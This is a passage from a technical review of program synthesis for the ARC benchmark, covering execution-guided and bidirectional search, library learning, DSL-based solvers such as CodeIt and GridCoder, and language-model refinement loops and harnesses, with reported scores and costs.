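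On the mirror task from the first section, suppose the search has already applied `hflip` to the first demonstration. A model that predicts the whole program at once has to work out internally what the flip would produce. A model with execution guidance gets the flipped grid [[2,1],[4,3]] as an input, alongside the original [[1,2],[3,4]] and the target [[1,2,2,1],[3,4,4,3]]. The target is the original and flipped grids side by side, so `hstack` should be easy to predict. If execution guidance raises the probability of each correct step from 0.3 to 0.6, the limit for a four-step program falls from 123 tries to 7.

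Zohar and Wolf (2018), in *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector*, tested how much it helps to show the network a partial program's intermediate results. Their system, PCCoder, used DeepCoder's list language and predicted one statement at a time, including its arguments. The network also predicted which intermediate results the program no longer needed, so that they could be dropped to make room for new ones. Given 1,000 seconds per task, PCCoder solved 83% of 1,000 test tasks whose programs had eight statements. It solved 4% when the network received only the original inputs and outputs.

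This is strong evidence that execution guidance helps to find programs that fit the examples, but Zohar and Wolf counted any such program as a success and didn't test it on new inputs. For the longer tasks, PCCoder often found programs shorter than the originals. A network trained with ten examples per task solved 78% of tasks when given ten examples at test time and 84% when given only five, presumably because more programs fit five examples than ten. In ARC, where the answer has to be right on a new grid, some of those additional programs might fail.

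*Write, Execute, Assess* (Ellis, Nye and colleagues, 2019) added a second prediction, the probability that a partial program will lead to a solution. The search extended each partial program in a population, then replaced the unpromising ones with copies of the better ones. In one experiment, the programs had to reproduce 3D shapes, and each line of code had about 1.3 million possibilities, nearly as many as there are four-step programs in the 34-primitive language. The full system found programs of up to 19 lines, while the best version with a component removed found none longer than three. On text-editing problems, the full system solved more than earlier methods did, with a tenth of the search steps.

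Execution guidance calls the network at every step, whereas predicting the whole program at once takes only one call. These calls took up most of the running time in the shape experiments. Given enough time, a system that never ran its partial programs could compete with the weaker execution-guided versions. The number of programs tried is therefore an incomplete measure of running time, since a slower model saves time only if it reduces the number of tries enough to offset the extra time spent on network calls.

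Running partial programs also lets a search detect when two of them produce the same result and drop one. Two left-to-right flips, for example, give back the original grid. Levin tree search can do this safely if the model's predictions depend only on the current state. But in ARC, safety also depends on which grids count as the state. On the two-column demonstrations of the mirror task, `hflip(x)` and `colshift(x)` produce identical grids, so a search that compares only the demonstration grids would discard one program, possibly the correct one. Including the test input in the comparison would distinguish them.

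### Working backwards

A search can also start from the output. If the last operation was a flip, flipping the output gives the grid that the rest of the program must produce. Other operations are only conditionally invertible, which means they can be undone only if some of their inputs are known. With `hstack`, if the output is [[1,2,2,1],[3,4,4,3]] and the left-hand grid is [[1,2],[3,4]], the right-hand grid must be [[2,1],[4,3]]. The remaining problem is to turn the left-hand grid into the right-hand one, which takes one flip.

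If a search works forwards for half the steps and backwards for the other half, each side explores about *b*^(*d*/2) possibilities, and the total can approach 2*b*^(*d*/2). With 34 choices at each of four steps, this is 2,312, compared with 1,336,336 for a search in one direction. Getting close to this total requires operations that are easy to reverse. Cropping is hard to reverse because the output contains no information about the cells outside the crop. `hstack` is also hard to reverse when neither input is known, since a four-column grid could have come from three different splits.

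*FlashMeta* (Polozov and Gulwani, 2015) turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. For each operation, a programmer handwrites a witness function, which takes the desired output and works out what the operation's arguments would have to be. If there are several possibilities, it returns all of them, and the system solves each smaller problem in the same way. Programmers can reuse these functions in other languages that contain the same operation. Microsoft used the method in commercial tools that learn text edits from examples.

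Every program that this process completes fits the examples, but Vijayakumar and colleagues report that up to 10^20 programs in a text-editing language may fit one to three examples. They therefore trained their network to predict which branch contains the program most likely to work on new inputs, as judged by a separate scoring function. Each subproblem can be treated independently, so a few hundred tasks yielded about 400,000 training decisions. The system was up to 12 times faster than the search without a network on some tasks, but slower on others because it kept calling the network without ruling out enough branches. A more accurate network took so long to run that it would have cancelled out the gain in speed.

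Alford and colleagues combined backward steps with execution guidance. The benefit was clearest on a number puzzle in which the solver starts from 2 and has to reach a target by doubling or adding 1. It is hard to tell which to do first when working forwards, but a solver working back from the target can subtract 1 from an odd number and halve an even one, so 7 leads to 6, 3 and 2. The two-way system solved every held-out puzzle after one pass through its training data, while the forward-only system failed on them. But the two did equally well on a set of ARC symmetry tasks.

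Their results on another number game, in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to make 24, are harder to interpret. The two-way system solved 85% of the deepest puzzles, against 67% for the forward-only one. But it also solved 95% of the puzzles that needed only one operation, against 87%, and working backwards should make no difference there. Alford and colleagues call this suspicious, and some of the advantage on the deeper puzzles may have come from easier training rather than a shorter search.

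### Adding operations to the language

Library learning shortens programs by turning recurring code into new operations, as Alford and colleagues' system did. *MADIL* describes DreamCoder as alternating between solving tasks with a guided search and adding operations that compress the programs it has found.

Each new operation also adds a choice at every step. Suppose the language has five operations and a task needs eight steps, giving 5^8 = 390,625 programs to search. If the system adds five operations and they halve the length of the solution, there are only 10^4 = 10,000. But if they shorten it only to six steps, there are 10^6 = 1,000,000, more than before. In this case the larger library reduces the search only if it shortens the solution to five steps or fewer.

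A task that doesn't use any of the new operations still needs eight steps, and the search now covers 10^8 programs, 256 times as many as with the original language. The library therefore speeds up search on tasks that resemble the ones it came from and slows it down on the rest. A proposal model can reduce the slowdown by giving the new operations low probabilities on tasks where they aren't useful, but only if it can identify those tasks.

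### Tasks unlike the training data

The search guarantees hold for any task, but they depend on the probability the model gives the right program, which may be low on an unfamiliar task. In the Sokoban experiment, the model had learned only from about the easiest 65% of levels. Levin tree search still solved all 1,000 test levels, but more than half of the 6.6 million positions it explored came from two levels where the model guided it poorly.

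A guided search should cope with a new task if the model can predict most of the steps. For example, if three of four steps have a probability of 0.3 and the unfamiliar one has 0.001, the limit is about 37,000 programs, still far fewer than a blind search would need. If the model's predictions are misleading at every step, the search may do worse than it would with no model. Guidance can't help if the language can't express the rule.

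Whether a new combination of familiar operations is unfamiliar to a model depends on what the model has learned to respond to. DeepCoder's predictions sped up the search for programs longer than those in its training data, though Balog and colleagues attribute part of the speedup to the search, which could add functions the network had missed. In the text-editing system of Vijayakumar and colleagues, the network had learned to associate punctuation in an output strongly with programs that join pieces of text. When the task was to extract the first item from a list of map coordinates, the decimal point wrongly triggered this association, and the search returned a program that wouldn't work on similar inputs.

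*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) tested new combinations directly, with a system that learns its own programming language. It was nearly perfect on tasks like those in its training data. On tasks that required longer programs, new combinations or simpler parts of familiar programs, it solved between 0% and 23% when it searched among the programs that training had made likely. When it adjusted a program step by step to reduce errors on the new task's examples, it solved between 91% and 100%. The system could therefore represent the right programs, but its learned probabilities were a poor guide to finding them.

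## Systems that search a small hand-written language

The baseline for learned guides was a brute-force search with no neural network. Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, ran a contest on ARC in 2020. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as icecuber, won with this hand-coded search, which solved about 20% of the private tasks.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe how Wind's solver works. Wind wrote 142 functions that each turn one grid into another. The solver applies them to the input grids, then to the results, and stores every grid it makes. If a chain of functions reproduces the output in every demonstration, that chain is the program. Otherwise, a final step combines several stored grids to match the demonstration outputs as closely as it can, so the solver can still submit an answer.

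With three guesses per test input, the solver got 209 of the 400 public training tasks and 160 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. The evaluation score is inflated because Wind had based the functions on hand-made solutions to 100 evaluation tasks. Butt, Manczak and colleagues (2024), in *CodeIt*, cite Wind's comment that a language designed from the training tasks did poorly and that results improved after Wind used the evaluation tasks to shape it. If the solver got all 100 of the tasks Wind worked through, it got 60 of the other 300, or 20%, the same as its private score.

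Bober-Irizar and Banerjee list three ways such a search can fail. The language may be unable to express the rule. The right program may exist but take too long to find. Or the search may find a program that fits the demonstrations but gives the wrong answer on the test. Python can express any ARC rule, so a search through random Python programs would avoid the first problem, but it would almost never reach the right program in time. A learned guide mainly helps with search time. The systems below also include attempts to improve the language, with mixed results.

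### Growing the language

Alford and colleagues started with a tiny language and used DreamCoder, the library-learning system from the previous section, to extend it.

The first experiment with DreamCoder here used six made-up tasks, each of which involved drawing a line or moving an object in one of three directions. The language could rotate a grid but could only draw and move downwards. To draw a line to the left, a program had to rotate the grid, draw downwards and rotate the grid back. Moving an object to the left took the same rotations, with a downward move between them. From these solutions, DreamCoder extracted operations that were more general than the ones it started with.

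DreamCoder was then given 36 ARC training tasks about symmetry and five operations: flip a grid vertically, rotate it clockwise, take its left half, overlay two grids, and stack two grids vertically. In each round, it tried to solve every task, then compressed its solutions into new operations. It solved 16 tasks at first, 17 after one round of compression, 19 after another, and 22 by the end.

One of the operations the system learned places two grids side by side. It reflects both grids across the diagonal, stacks them vertically, and reflects the result back, which takes seven uses of the original five operations. With shortcuts like this, the search eventually solved tasks that mirror a grid in both directions, which it couldn't feasibly have done with the original operations alone.

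Each round had the same time limit, and an unchanged language would have produced the same programs in the same order. The six extra tasks are therefore good evidence for library learning, but not for learned guidance, because Alford and colleagues used plain enumeration. They considered DreamCoder's neural guide too weak for ARC. They had also chosen tasks that suited the five operations, and they didn't test the enlarged language on tasks outside the 36.

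Library learning helped Bober-Irizar and Banerjee much less when they adapted DreamCoder to the full public task sets. They wrote a richer language, PeARL, with 77 operations for things like splitting a grid into objects, filling holes and counting colours. Library learning added only a few solved tasks, perhaps because PeARL already contained most of the useful shortcuts. In some later rounds the score fell. The new operations had appeared in many solutions, so the search rated them as likely and used them where simpler ones would have worked, which made solutions longer and more likely to fail on the test.

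### Searching from both ends

Alford and colleagues' second system worked backwards as well as forwards. They wanted it to imitate how a person might solve a task that turns a 3-by-3 grid into a 9-by-9 one. The person first notices that the output consists of copies of the input, without yet knowing what determines their positions. The person then sees that the positions match the cells of one colour, and finally that this colour is the most common one. Each observation leaves the person with a smaller question to answer.

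The system keeps a graph of grids. A grid is grounded if the operations chosen so far can produce it from the input, and ungrounded if it is still only a target. The system can apply an operation to grounded grids to produce a new grounded grid, or undo an operation from a target to produce a new target. To undo a conditionally invertible operation, such as `hstack`, it also needs one of the operation's inputs to be grounded.

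On the mirror task from the first section, two moves are enough:

| Move | Grid | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the input | [[1,2],[3,4]] | Grounded |
| Start with the output | [[1,2,2,1],[3,4,4,3]] | Ungrounded |
| Undo `hstack`, with the input on the left | [[2,1],[4,3]] | Ungrounded |
| Apply `hflip` to the input | [[2,1],[4,3]] | Grounded |

The last move produces the target grid introduced in the third row. This grounds the target and therefore the output, so the program is complete.

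A neural network condenses the whole graph into one set of numbers, picks an operation, and then picks the grids to apply it to. Alford and colleagues first trained the network on random programs in which they had converted some of the steps nearest the output into backward moves. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for solving a task and a penalty of 1 for choosing an invalid operation.

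The test used 18 of the symmetry tasks and a language that could flip, rotate and stack grids in either direction. The system solved 14 of the tasks in thirty minutes, as did a version that could only work forwards. The programs may have been too short for backward moves to help. In this language, even mirroring a grid in both directions takes only four steps: flip, stack, flip, stack.

The advantage appeared only in the two number games described in the previous section. The two-way system's lead of 85% to 67% on the hardest 24 Game puzzles is doubtful, partly because of the suspicious result on one-operation puzzles. The percentages also come from the last 1,000 rounds of training, not a separate test, and up to 40% of the hardest-level puzzles have a shorter solution.

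The result on the doubling puzzle is clearer. The two-way system needed only one pass through the training data, while even fifty weren't enough for the forward-only system. However, the puzzle has just two operations, and both are exactly reversible, whereas many operations in ARC are not.

### Training a guide without worked solutions

To learn which programs suit which tasks, a network needs tasks with known programs. ARC supplies only grids, so developers have to get the programs elsewhere.

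Bober-Irizar and Banerjee used DreamCoder's method of training on invented tasks. The system generates a random PeARL program, runs it on real ARC grids, and trains the network to predict the program from the results. The network outputs probabilities for which operation should supply each input of each other operation. At first it did well on the invented tasks, but its predictions were useless on real ones. The random programs were so convoluted that even a person couldn't have worked out the rules. Limiting the programs to a depth of three operations solved the problem.

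Ouellette generated tasks less randomly for GridCoder, the solver from the first section that scores whole programs by multiplying the probabilities of their steps. Ouellette looked for recurring patterns in the ARC training tasks and wrote a generator for each. One generator applies one or two operations to a grid, another splits a grid into equal parts and merges them cell by cell, and a third tiles rotated and mirrored copies. The generators produced about five million examples for the first version of GridCoder. These tasks look much more like ARC tasks than those made from random programs do, but a person had to identify the patterns.

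Batorski, Brinkmann and Swoboda (2026), in *NSA*, also trained on random programs, but added an extra stage. Their solver extends ARGA, an earlier language in which a program selects objects by properties such as size or colour and then changes them. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, predicts up to three operations the program is likely to need. A symbolic search then combines these operations and fills in the details. The transformer has 25.3 million parameters, compared with 452 million in GridCoder's network.

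Before the test, the transformer trained on 31,125 invented tasks. For each real task, it then trained on 2,500 more, which the system made by running random programs on that task's input grids. This test-time training adapted the network to the grids without revealing anything about the rule. The initial training also used input grids from the evaluation set, but never their correct outputs.

CodeIt, the system by Butt and colleagues, started from programs by Michael Hodel, who had written a DSL using only the 400 ARC training tasks, and a solution to each task. Butt and colleagues trained a language model with 220 million parameters on these programs and up to 19,200 random variations of them. Then, in each of 100 rounds, the model wrote up to 24 programs for every evaluation task, and they trained it on the results.

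Nearly all of these programs were wrong, but CodeIt still learned from them by changing the task to fit the program. Suppose the model writes `hstack(x, x)` for the mirror task. The first output should be [[1,2,2,1],[3,4,4,3]], but the program produces [[1,2,1,2],[3,4,3,4]]. The program is therefore a correct solution to a different task, which has the same inputs but the program's outputs. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, turns every program that runs into a training example. CodeIt trains more often on programs that reproduce some of the real outputs, so that the model doesn't forget them among the many invented tasks.

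### How much the guide adds

Batorski and colleagues ran the clearest comparison, because they used the same language and search procedure with and without the network. Each solver had one guess and up to 30 minutes per task.

| Version | Training tasks solved (of 400) | Evaluation tasks solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Original language, no network | 50 | 9 |
| Extended language, no network | 6 | 22 |
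| Extended language with network | 48 | 63 |
| With network and test-time training | 78 | 75 |

The network nearly tripled the score on the evaluation tasks, and test-time training added another 12. Batorski and colleagues conclude that enlarging the language without a guide hurts the search because there are more programs to try. The results on the training tasks support this, but on the evaluation tasks the larger language more than doubled the score. This is odd because the evaluation tasks are generally harder, and the paper doesn't explain it.

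In Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's comparison, each task got two minutes of processor time, and the guide almost doubled the number of training tasks solved. It reduced the number of programs tried before a solution by a factor of about ten. That may seem a small reward for so much less searching, but if each step had 77 options, a tenfold saving wouldn't pay for even one more step. (PeARL rules out many combinations, such as using a colour where a grid is required, so the real number of options is lower.)

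A simpler guide, which predicted how likely each operation was to appear but not where, did about as well as the full one. The network may therefore have learned which operations a task needs without learning much about how they fit together.

CodeIt solved 59 of the 400 evaluation tasks. A search that only mutated Hodel's programs solved 42, and one that wrote random programs solved 6. These were strong baselines, since Butt and colleagues let them write as many programs as CodeIt and checked each program against every task. They also removed parts of CodeIt one at a time:

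| Version | Solved by any program found | Solved by the model in its latest round |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59 | 49 |
| No priority for programs that match real outputs | 58 | 38 |
| Only one demonstration shown to the model | 51 | 34 |
| No training on the model's own programs | 45 | 13 |
| No relabelling | 42 | 24 |
| Language model starts from random weights | 35 | 9 |
| No mutated programs at the start | 20 | 17 |

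A model trained only on mutated programs solved 45 tasks, barely more than the 42 solved by mutation alone. Most of the gain came from training the model on its own attempts, and that gain disappeared without relabelling. The initial mutations mattered most. Butt and colleagues call them useful but not strictly necessary because the score kept rising without them, though it had reached only 20 tasks when training ended. They didn't test CodeIt without Hodel's 400 solutions, which took human effort to write and might be hard to replace.

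Ouellette compared several kinds of guidance on the 29 evaluation tasks that GridCoder's first language could express. With up to 15 minutes per task, GridCoder solved 23. Its network solved only 4 when it wrote programs without a search. Another search, which chose each step by counting the cells that already matched the target grid, solved 13 and required no training. The score fell to 11 when that count was replaced with a network trained to estimate the number of steps remaining. Misleading training data may have caused the drop, since three quarter turns in a row could count as three steps even though one operation does the same thing.

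One of Ouellette's examples shows how the search makes up for the network's mistakes. The task is to place four copies of a grid in a row, alternating between mirrored and unchanged. The network's most probable choices for the four positions were unchanged, unchanged, mirrored, unchanged, so the first was wrong. But it gave the right choices probabilities of 0.17, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.31, and gave the choices in the rest of the program probabilities close to 1. The product of all these probabilities, about 0.0071, is the probability of the right program. A best-first search will therefore find it within 140 tries, by the 1/*p* limit from the previous section.

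### Unfamiliar program structures

In that example, the network's predictions for how to change each copy were uncertain, but it gave a probability of at least 99% to every step that arranged the copies in a row. This confidence is a problem when a task needs an arrangement that wasn't in the network's training tasks. GridCoder failed on a task with five copies in a row because its training tasks never had more than four. The network gave the right structure a probability close to zero, so the search was unlikely to reach it.

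Ouellette tested this weakness with ten tasks whose structures didn't appear in the training data. One was an ARC evaluation task and the rest were new. Some required a new combination of operations from the training data, such as cropping the largest object and then merging its two halves. GridCoder solved one of the ten.

Ouellette then estimated what execution guidance could add. A task now counted as solved if GridCoder could reach the answer by starting a new search from a grid that one of its earlier programs had produced. Eight of the ten tasks met this standard. One of the other two needed two rows of four copies, but the network kept predicting a 3-by-3 arrangement, so none of its partial solutions were useful.

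The eight successes are an upper estimate. A real solver would have to find the useful grid among many useless ones, and the experiment didn't include the time for this search. It also didn't involve a network trained to use intermediate results, which came later with GridCoder 2. Still, the gap between one and eight suggests that GridCoder could often find the parts of a solution but couldn't combine them in one attempt.

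### Searches without a neural guide

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) guides its search with an evolutionary algorithm instead of a neural network. The algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines its best candidates. Each candidate contains a program, settings for dividing the grid into objects, and settings for drawing the result. The search can therefore treat a shape as one object in one task and as separate cells in another.

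The search ranks imperfect candidates by comparing the individual cells of the predicted and correct grids, as well as the number, colour, shape and position of their objects. With two minutes per task, it solved 184 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. It solved 153 when it ranked candidates only by how many demonstrations they reproduced exactly, and 107 when it generated candidates at random instead of evolving them. A hand-written measure of progress can therefore guide a search quite well.

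With 64 minutes per task and two guesses, the solver solved 110 of the 400 evaluation tasks. That is more than any system in this section with a learned guide, though several of those had less time or fewer guesses. On ARC-AGI-2, it solved only 3 of the 120 public evaluation tasks.

Case and Danger's solver, AlexNot, did much better, solving 16 of the same 120 tasks (13.33%). It also uses an evolutionary search, but its pattern-matchers suggest what to try. It needs only 30 seconds of processor time per task, which costs $0.000035. The two solvers use different languages and different guides, so the scores alone don't show why AlexNot did better.

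Case and Danger describe AlexNot's score of 13.33% as on a par with the top three scores on private tasks in 2025. ARC Prize lists third place at 12.6%, but AlexNot's score comes from public tasks.

AlexNot is fast enough that Case and Danger could run it alongside NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24.0%. The two systems together scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, so AlexNot probably solved some tasks that NVARC couldn't. The size of the gain is uncertain because the leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks, while NVARC's winning score comes from the private ones.

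### Programs that fit and still fail

More search time doesn't always produce more correct answers. When Favole and colleagues raised the time limit from 14 minutes to 64, their solver found programs that fit the demonstrations of 18 more ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, but it solved only 7 more. On the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, it found fitting programs for 10 tasks instead of 7, but still solved 3.

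Longer programs were less reliable. On the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, 95% of the one-rule programs that fit the demonstrations also passed the test, compared with 77% of those with two rules and 47% of those with four or more. Favole and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that length causes the errors, since harder tasks tend to need longer programs. But there are many more long programs than short ones, so more of them will fit the demonstrations by accident.

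In one task, their solver found a program that draws a line from each isolated cell until the line hits another object, which was correct in all four demonstrations. The test grid contained extra cells that happened to line up with objects, and the program drew lines from those too, which nothing in the demonstrations ruled out.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's solver found fitting programs for 98 of the 800 tasks they tried and got 10 of those 98 wrong, an error rate of about 10%. On the evaluation tasks alone, it got 5 of 23 wrong, or 22%. Their reported error rate of 1.25% is a share of all 800 tasks, including those for which the solver found no program. A guide can reduce these errors only by ranking the intended rule above others that fit, as it did on the mirror task.

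### What the language leaves out

GridCoder's first language had 74 operations and could express only 29 of the 400 evaluation tasks, so even a perfect guide couldn't have scored above 7.25%. Adding 24 operations and corresponding training tasks raised the number of solved tasks from 23 to 33. GridCoder's score on the hidden test set rose from 0% to 1%.

Favole and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 160 simpler puzzles grouped by concept, to look for gaps in their language. They added operations until their solver's score on it rose from 36.9% to 99.4%. The same additions raised its score on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks from 73 to 110. They made no difference on the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, which more often require several rules at once. Some tasks also have a colour key in the grid showing which colour each object should become, which the language cannot express directly.

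The tasks a solver can do also seem to depend more on the language than on the search method. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee drew on Wind's functions when they designed PeARL. Their guided search solved 70 training tasks, and Wind's brute-force search had solved all but four of those. GPT-4, which predicted grids directly without a DSL, solved 85 training tasks, but only 37% of those the guided search solved.

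Scores on the full ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set therefore say little about how good each guide is:

| Solver | Neural guide | Guesses per test input | Tasks solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's 2020 winner | No | 3 | 160 |
| Favole and colleagues | No | 2 | 110 |
| Batorski and colleagues | Yes | 1 | 75 |
| Butt and colleagues | Yes | 3 | 59 |
| Ouellette | Yes | 1 | 33 |
| Bober-Irizar and Banerjee | Yes | 3 | 18 |

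The two solvers without a neural network rank highest, although neural guides improved the search in each study that tested them. Wind's total benefits from a language built around evaluation tasks. CodeIt's total is easier to trust in this respect, because Hodel designed its language without using those tasks. Of the four systems with neural guides, only GridCoder has a reported score on hidden tasks, and it was far below Wind's 20%.

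Scores on hand-picked tasks are even harder to interpret. In *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Rocha, Dutra and Costa (2024) built a solver that describes grids as points, lines and rectangles and searches for logical rules that relate them. It solved all five tasks they tried, but they had chosen tasks that needed only those shapes and had used at least one of the five while developing the solver. The result shows that logical rules can solve such tasks, but not how many ARC tasks are like them.

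Researchers are still designing languages for ARC. Joffe and Eliasmith (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, describe a new solver that writes programs about objects in a purpose-built DSL. The highest scores now come from other approaches. Frieder's system, which reached 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, has language-model agents write and test programs without a list of permitted operations.

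## Language models that write and revise candidate programs

A solver that writes its programs in Python can express any ARC rule, but it has far more programs to choose from. On the mirror task from the first section, the right one takes two lines:

```
def transform(grid):
    return [row + row[::-1] for row in grid]
```

`row[::-1]` is the usual Python for a reversed list. The expression `row + row[::-1]` has only 15 characters, but there are about 5 × 10^29 strings of 15 keyboard characters. Most of them aren't valid Python, and a blind search could never try them all.

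A language model makes the search practical because it gives a high probability to the kind of code people write. It writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the function above takes 20 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, it will write exactly this function about 1% of the time. The chance that it expresses the same rule in some form is higher, because it could also write the rule in other ways, such as with a loop instead of a one-line expression.

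These probabilities come from pretraining on text and code that people mostly wrote for other purposes, so developers don't have to invent training tasks with known programs like those Ouellette and others made for their guides.

Language models can also use more forms of feedback. With execution guidance, a proposal model gets the grids that a partial program has produced. A language model accepts any text, so the solver can give it a complete program with Python's error message, or with the wrong grid next to the right one, and ask for a revision.

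### The loop step by step

Most of these solvers follow some version of the same procedure:

1. The solver writes the task out as text and asks the model for a Python function that turns each input into its output. The format matters. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, compared nine ways of writing grids and found that a poor choice cost around 10% in performance relative to comma-separated rows.
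2. The model writes several programs. They differ because the solver picks each token partly at random.
3. The solver runs every program on every demonstration input. It does this in a sandbox, an isolated process with a time limit, since some programs crash and others never finish.
4. It ranks the programs by how many demonstrations they reproduce.
5. If no program reproduces them all, the solver takes the most promising ones and builds a new prompt from each. The prompt contains the program, the input it failed on, the correct output and the program's own output. The model writes a revised program, and the solver goes back to step 3.
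6. The solver runs the best programs on the test input and groups those that give the same answer. It submits the answers of the two largest groups.

Suppose the model first writes `row + row` for the mirror task. On the first demonstration, the top row comes out as 1, 2, 1, 2 instead of 1, 2, 2, 1. If the next prompt shows both the actual and expected rows, the model has a good chance of reversing the second half.

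Chollet and colleagues call this kind of cycle a refinement loop and treat it as the main theme of ARC research in 2025. Their definition also covers test-time training, which improves a network's weights instead of a program.

### How many programs to sample

If each program has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, the chance that *k* programs are all wrong is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of getting at least one right program is therefore

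```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With *p* at 1%, ten programs give a 9.6% chance of success, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

| Chance that one program is right | 10 programs | 100 programs | 1,000 programs | 8,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 55% |

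The formula applies to a single task, so using an average *p* over many tasks can be badly misleading. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, had a language model write five programs for each of the 400 public evaluation tasks, and 46.4% of the programs were right. If every task had that same chance, five programs would include a right one on about 96% of tasks. The real figure was about 60%, because most of the five programs were right on some tasks and none were right on others. More samples help on tasks where the model is occasionally right, but not where *p* is close to zero.

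Moghe and Chin use a standard correction when they estimate what *k* attempts would achieve from *n* programs of which *c* are right:

```
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*. If two of five programs are correct, 3 of the 10 possible pairs contain neither, so two attempts chosen at random succeed 70% of the time. This rate measures how good the programs are before any selection. If a solver does better with its two submissions, the difference comes from how it chooses among the programs.

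### From sampling to evolution

In Hypothesis Search, a 2023 method by Ruocheng Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 first wrote several possible rules in English, then turned them into Python programs, which the solver checked against the demonstrations. Because it starts in English, the model can propose different ideas before it deals with the details of the code.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used much heavier sampling, with GPT-4o writing about 8,000 programs per task, some of them revisions of earlier ones. As the table shows, that many samples give a solver roughly even odds of finding a correct program when only one in 10,000 is right. His solver scored 43% on ARC-AGI-Pub, a leaderboard that allowed internet access and commercial models.

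In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Jeremy Berman writes that that result led him to wonder whether existing models might already be able to solve ARC with enough prodding. In his solver, Claude Sonnet 3.5 writes a first generation of programs. The solver scores each program on the demonstrations and puts the best ones into the prompts for the next generation. It scored 53.6% on 100 semi-private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

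In 2025 Berman kept the evolutionary procedure but replaced the Python programs with instructions in English. Some rules are easy to describe but awkward to program, especially when they depend on what counts as an object. However, a language model has to carry out the English instructions on each grid, and it may misapply a correct rule, which makes the check against the demonstrations less exact.

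Eric Pang's solver, also from 2025, evolves Python programs and builds a library of reusable ones as it goes. The idea comes from DreamCoder, but here the library programs are only suggestions in the prompt, and the model can write a program without them.

| Solver | What it revises | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Python programs | 43% | about $400 |
| Berman, 2024 | Python programs | 53.6% | $29 |
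| Berman, 2025 | English instructions | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Pang, 2025 | Python programs, with a library | 77.1% | $2.56 |

The costs come from Moghe and Chin, and some are estimates. They fell by a factor of more than 100 while the scores nearly doubled, but the table can't show how much of this came from better search, because the models improved at the same time. Berman's two solvers differ in both the model (Grok-4 in 2025) and the form of the rules, so the 26-point gain isn't evidence that English works better than Python for writing the rules.

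SOAR, which Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer built in 2025, alternates between searching for programs and fine-tuning its language model on the records of that search. The fine-tuning trains the model both to write programs from scratch and to revise failed ones. Like CodeIt, SOAR also learns from wrong programs through hindsight relabelling. It needs no DSL or human-written solutions.

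SOAR solved 52% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks. Chollet and colleagues describe the 52% as an improvement, but it is the score itself.

### Putting a loop around a stronger model

By late 2025, commercial models could solve many ARC-AGI-2 tasks without outside search. Several companies then built harnesses for them, which are programs that run the code a model writes, store the results and select the model's next prompt.

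The best-known harness came from the startup Poetiq. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the model writes code for a task, and the system runs the code, checks it and fixes errors. It then combines several independent runs. ARC Prize verified that the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

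That is 38 times the cost for 23 more points. The same money could have bought 38 separate answers from Gemini and a vote among them, and without that comparison it is unclear how much the feedback contributed. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task, so the gain doesn't depend on one company's model.

The harness scored higher and cost less to run with a stronger model. Using GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting, it scored 75% on the public evaluation tasks at under $8 per task. Poetiq warned that language models often do worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones, though it expected a smaller drop on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1.

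Symbolica (2026) tested three models on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with and without its own harness. In the harness, agents write and run code and can hand parts of a task to further agents. (An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as running a program, and see the results.)

| Model | Reasoning alone | With the harness | Gain in points | Share of the remaining errors removed |
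|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | 21.4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | 10.5 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | 6.3 | 30% |

The harness removed about the same share of errors from all three models. The gain in points was smaller for the better models because a model that already solves 79% of tasks has less left to gain. Poetiq's harness removed 33% of Gemini's errors.

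Changing the model made a bigger difference than adding the harness. Without the harness, Opus 4.6 scored 51 points higher than Opus 4.5. Longer reasoning may explain part of that gap, since Opus 4.6 had a budget of 120,000 tokens.

By April 2026, systems that run code could solve nearly all the public tasks. Wizwand's *Reasoning on ARC-AGI public evaluation set V2* lists 97.9% for Confluence Lab at $11.77 per task and 95.1% for Imbue at $8.71. Imbue's system, like Berman's first one, evolves code. Scores this high, on tasks that anyone can download, are of little use for judging which method is better.

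### When revision helps

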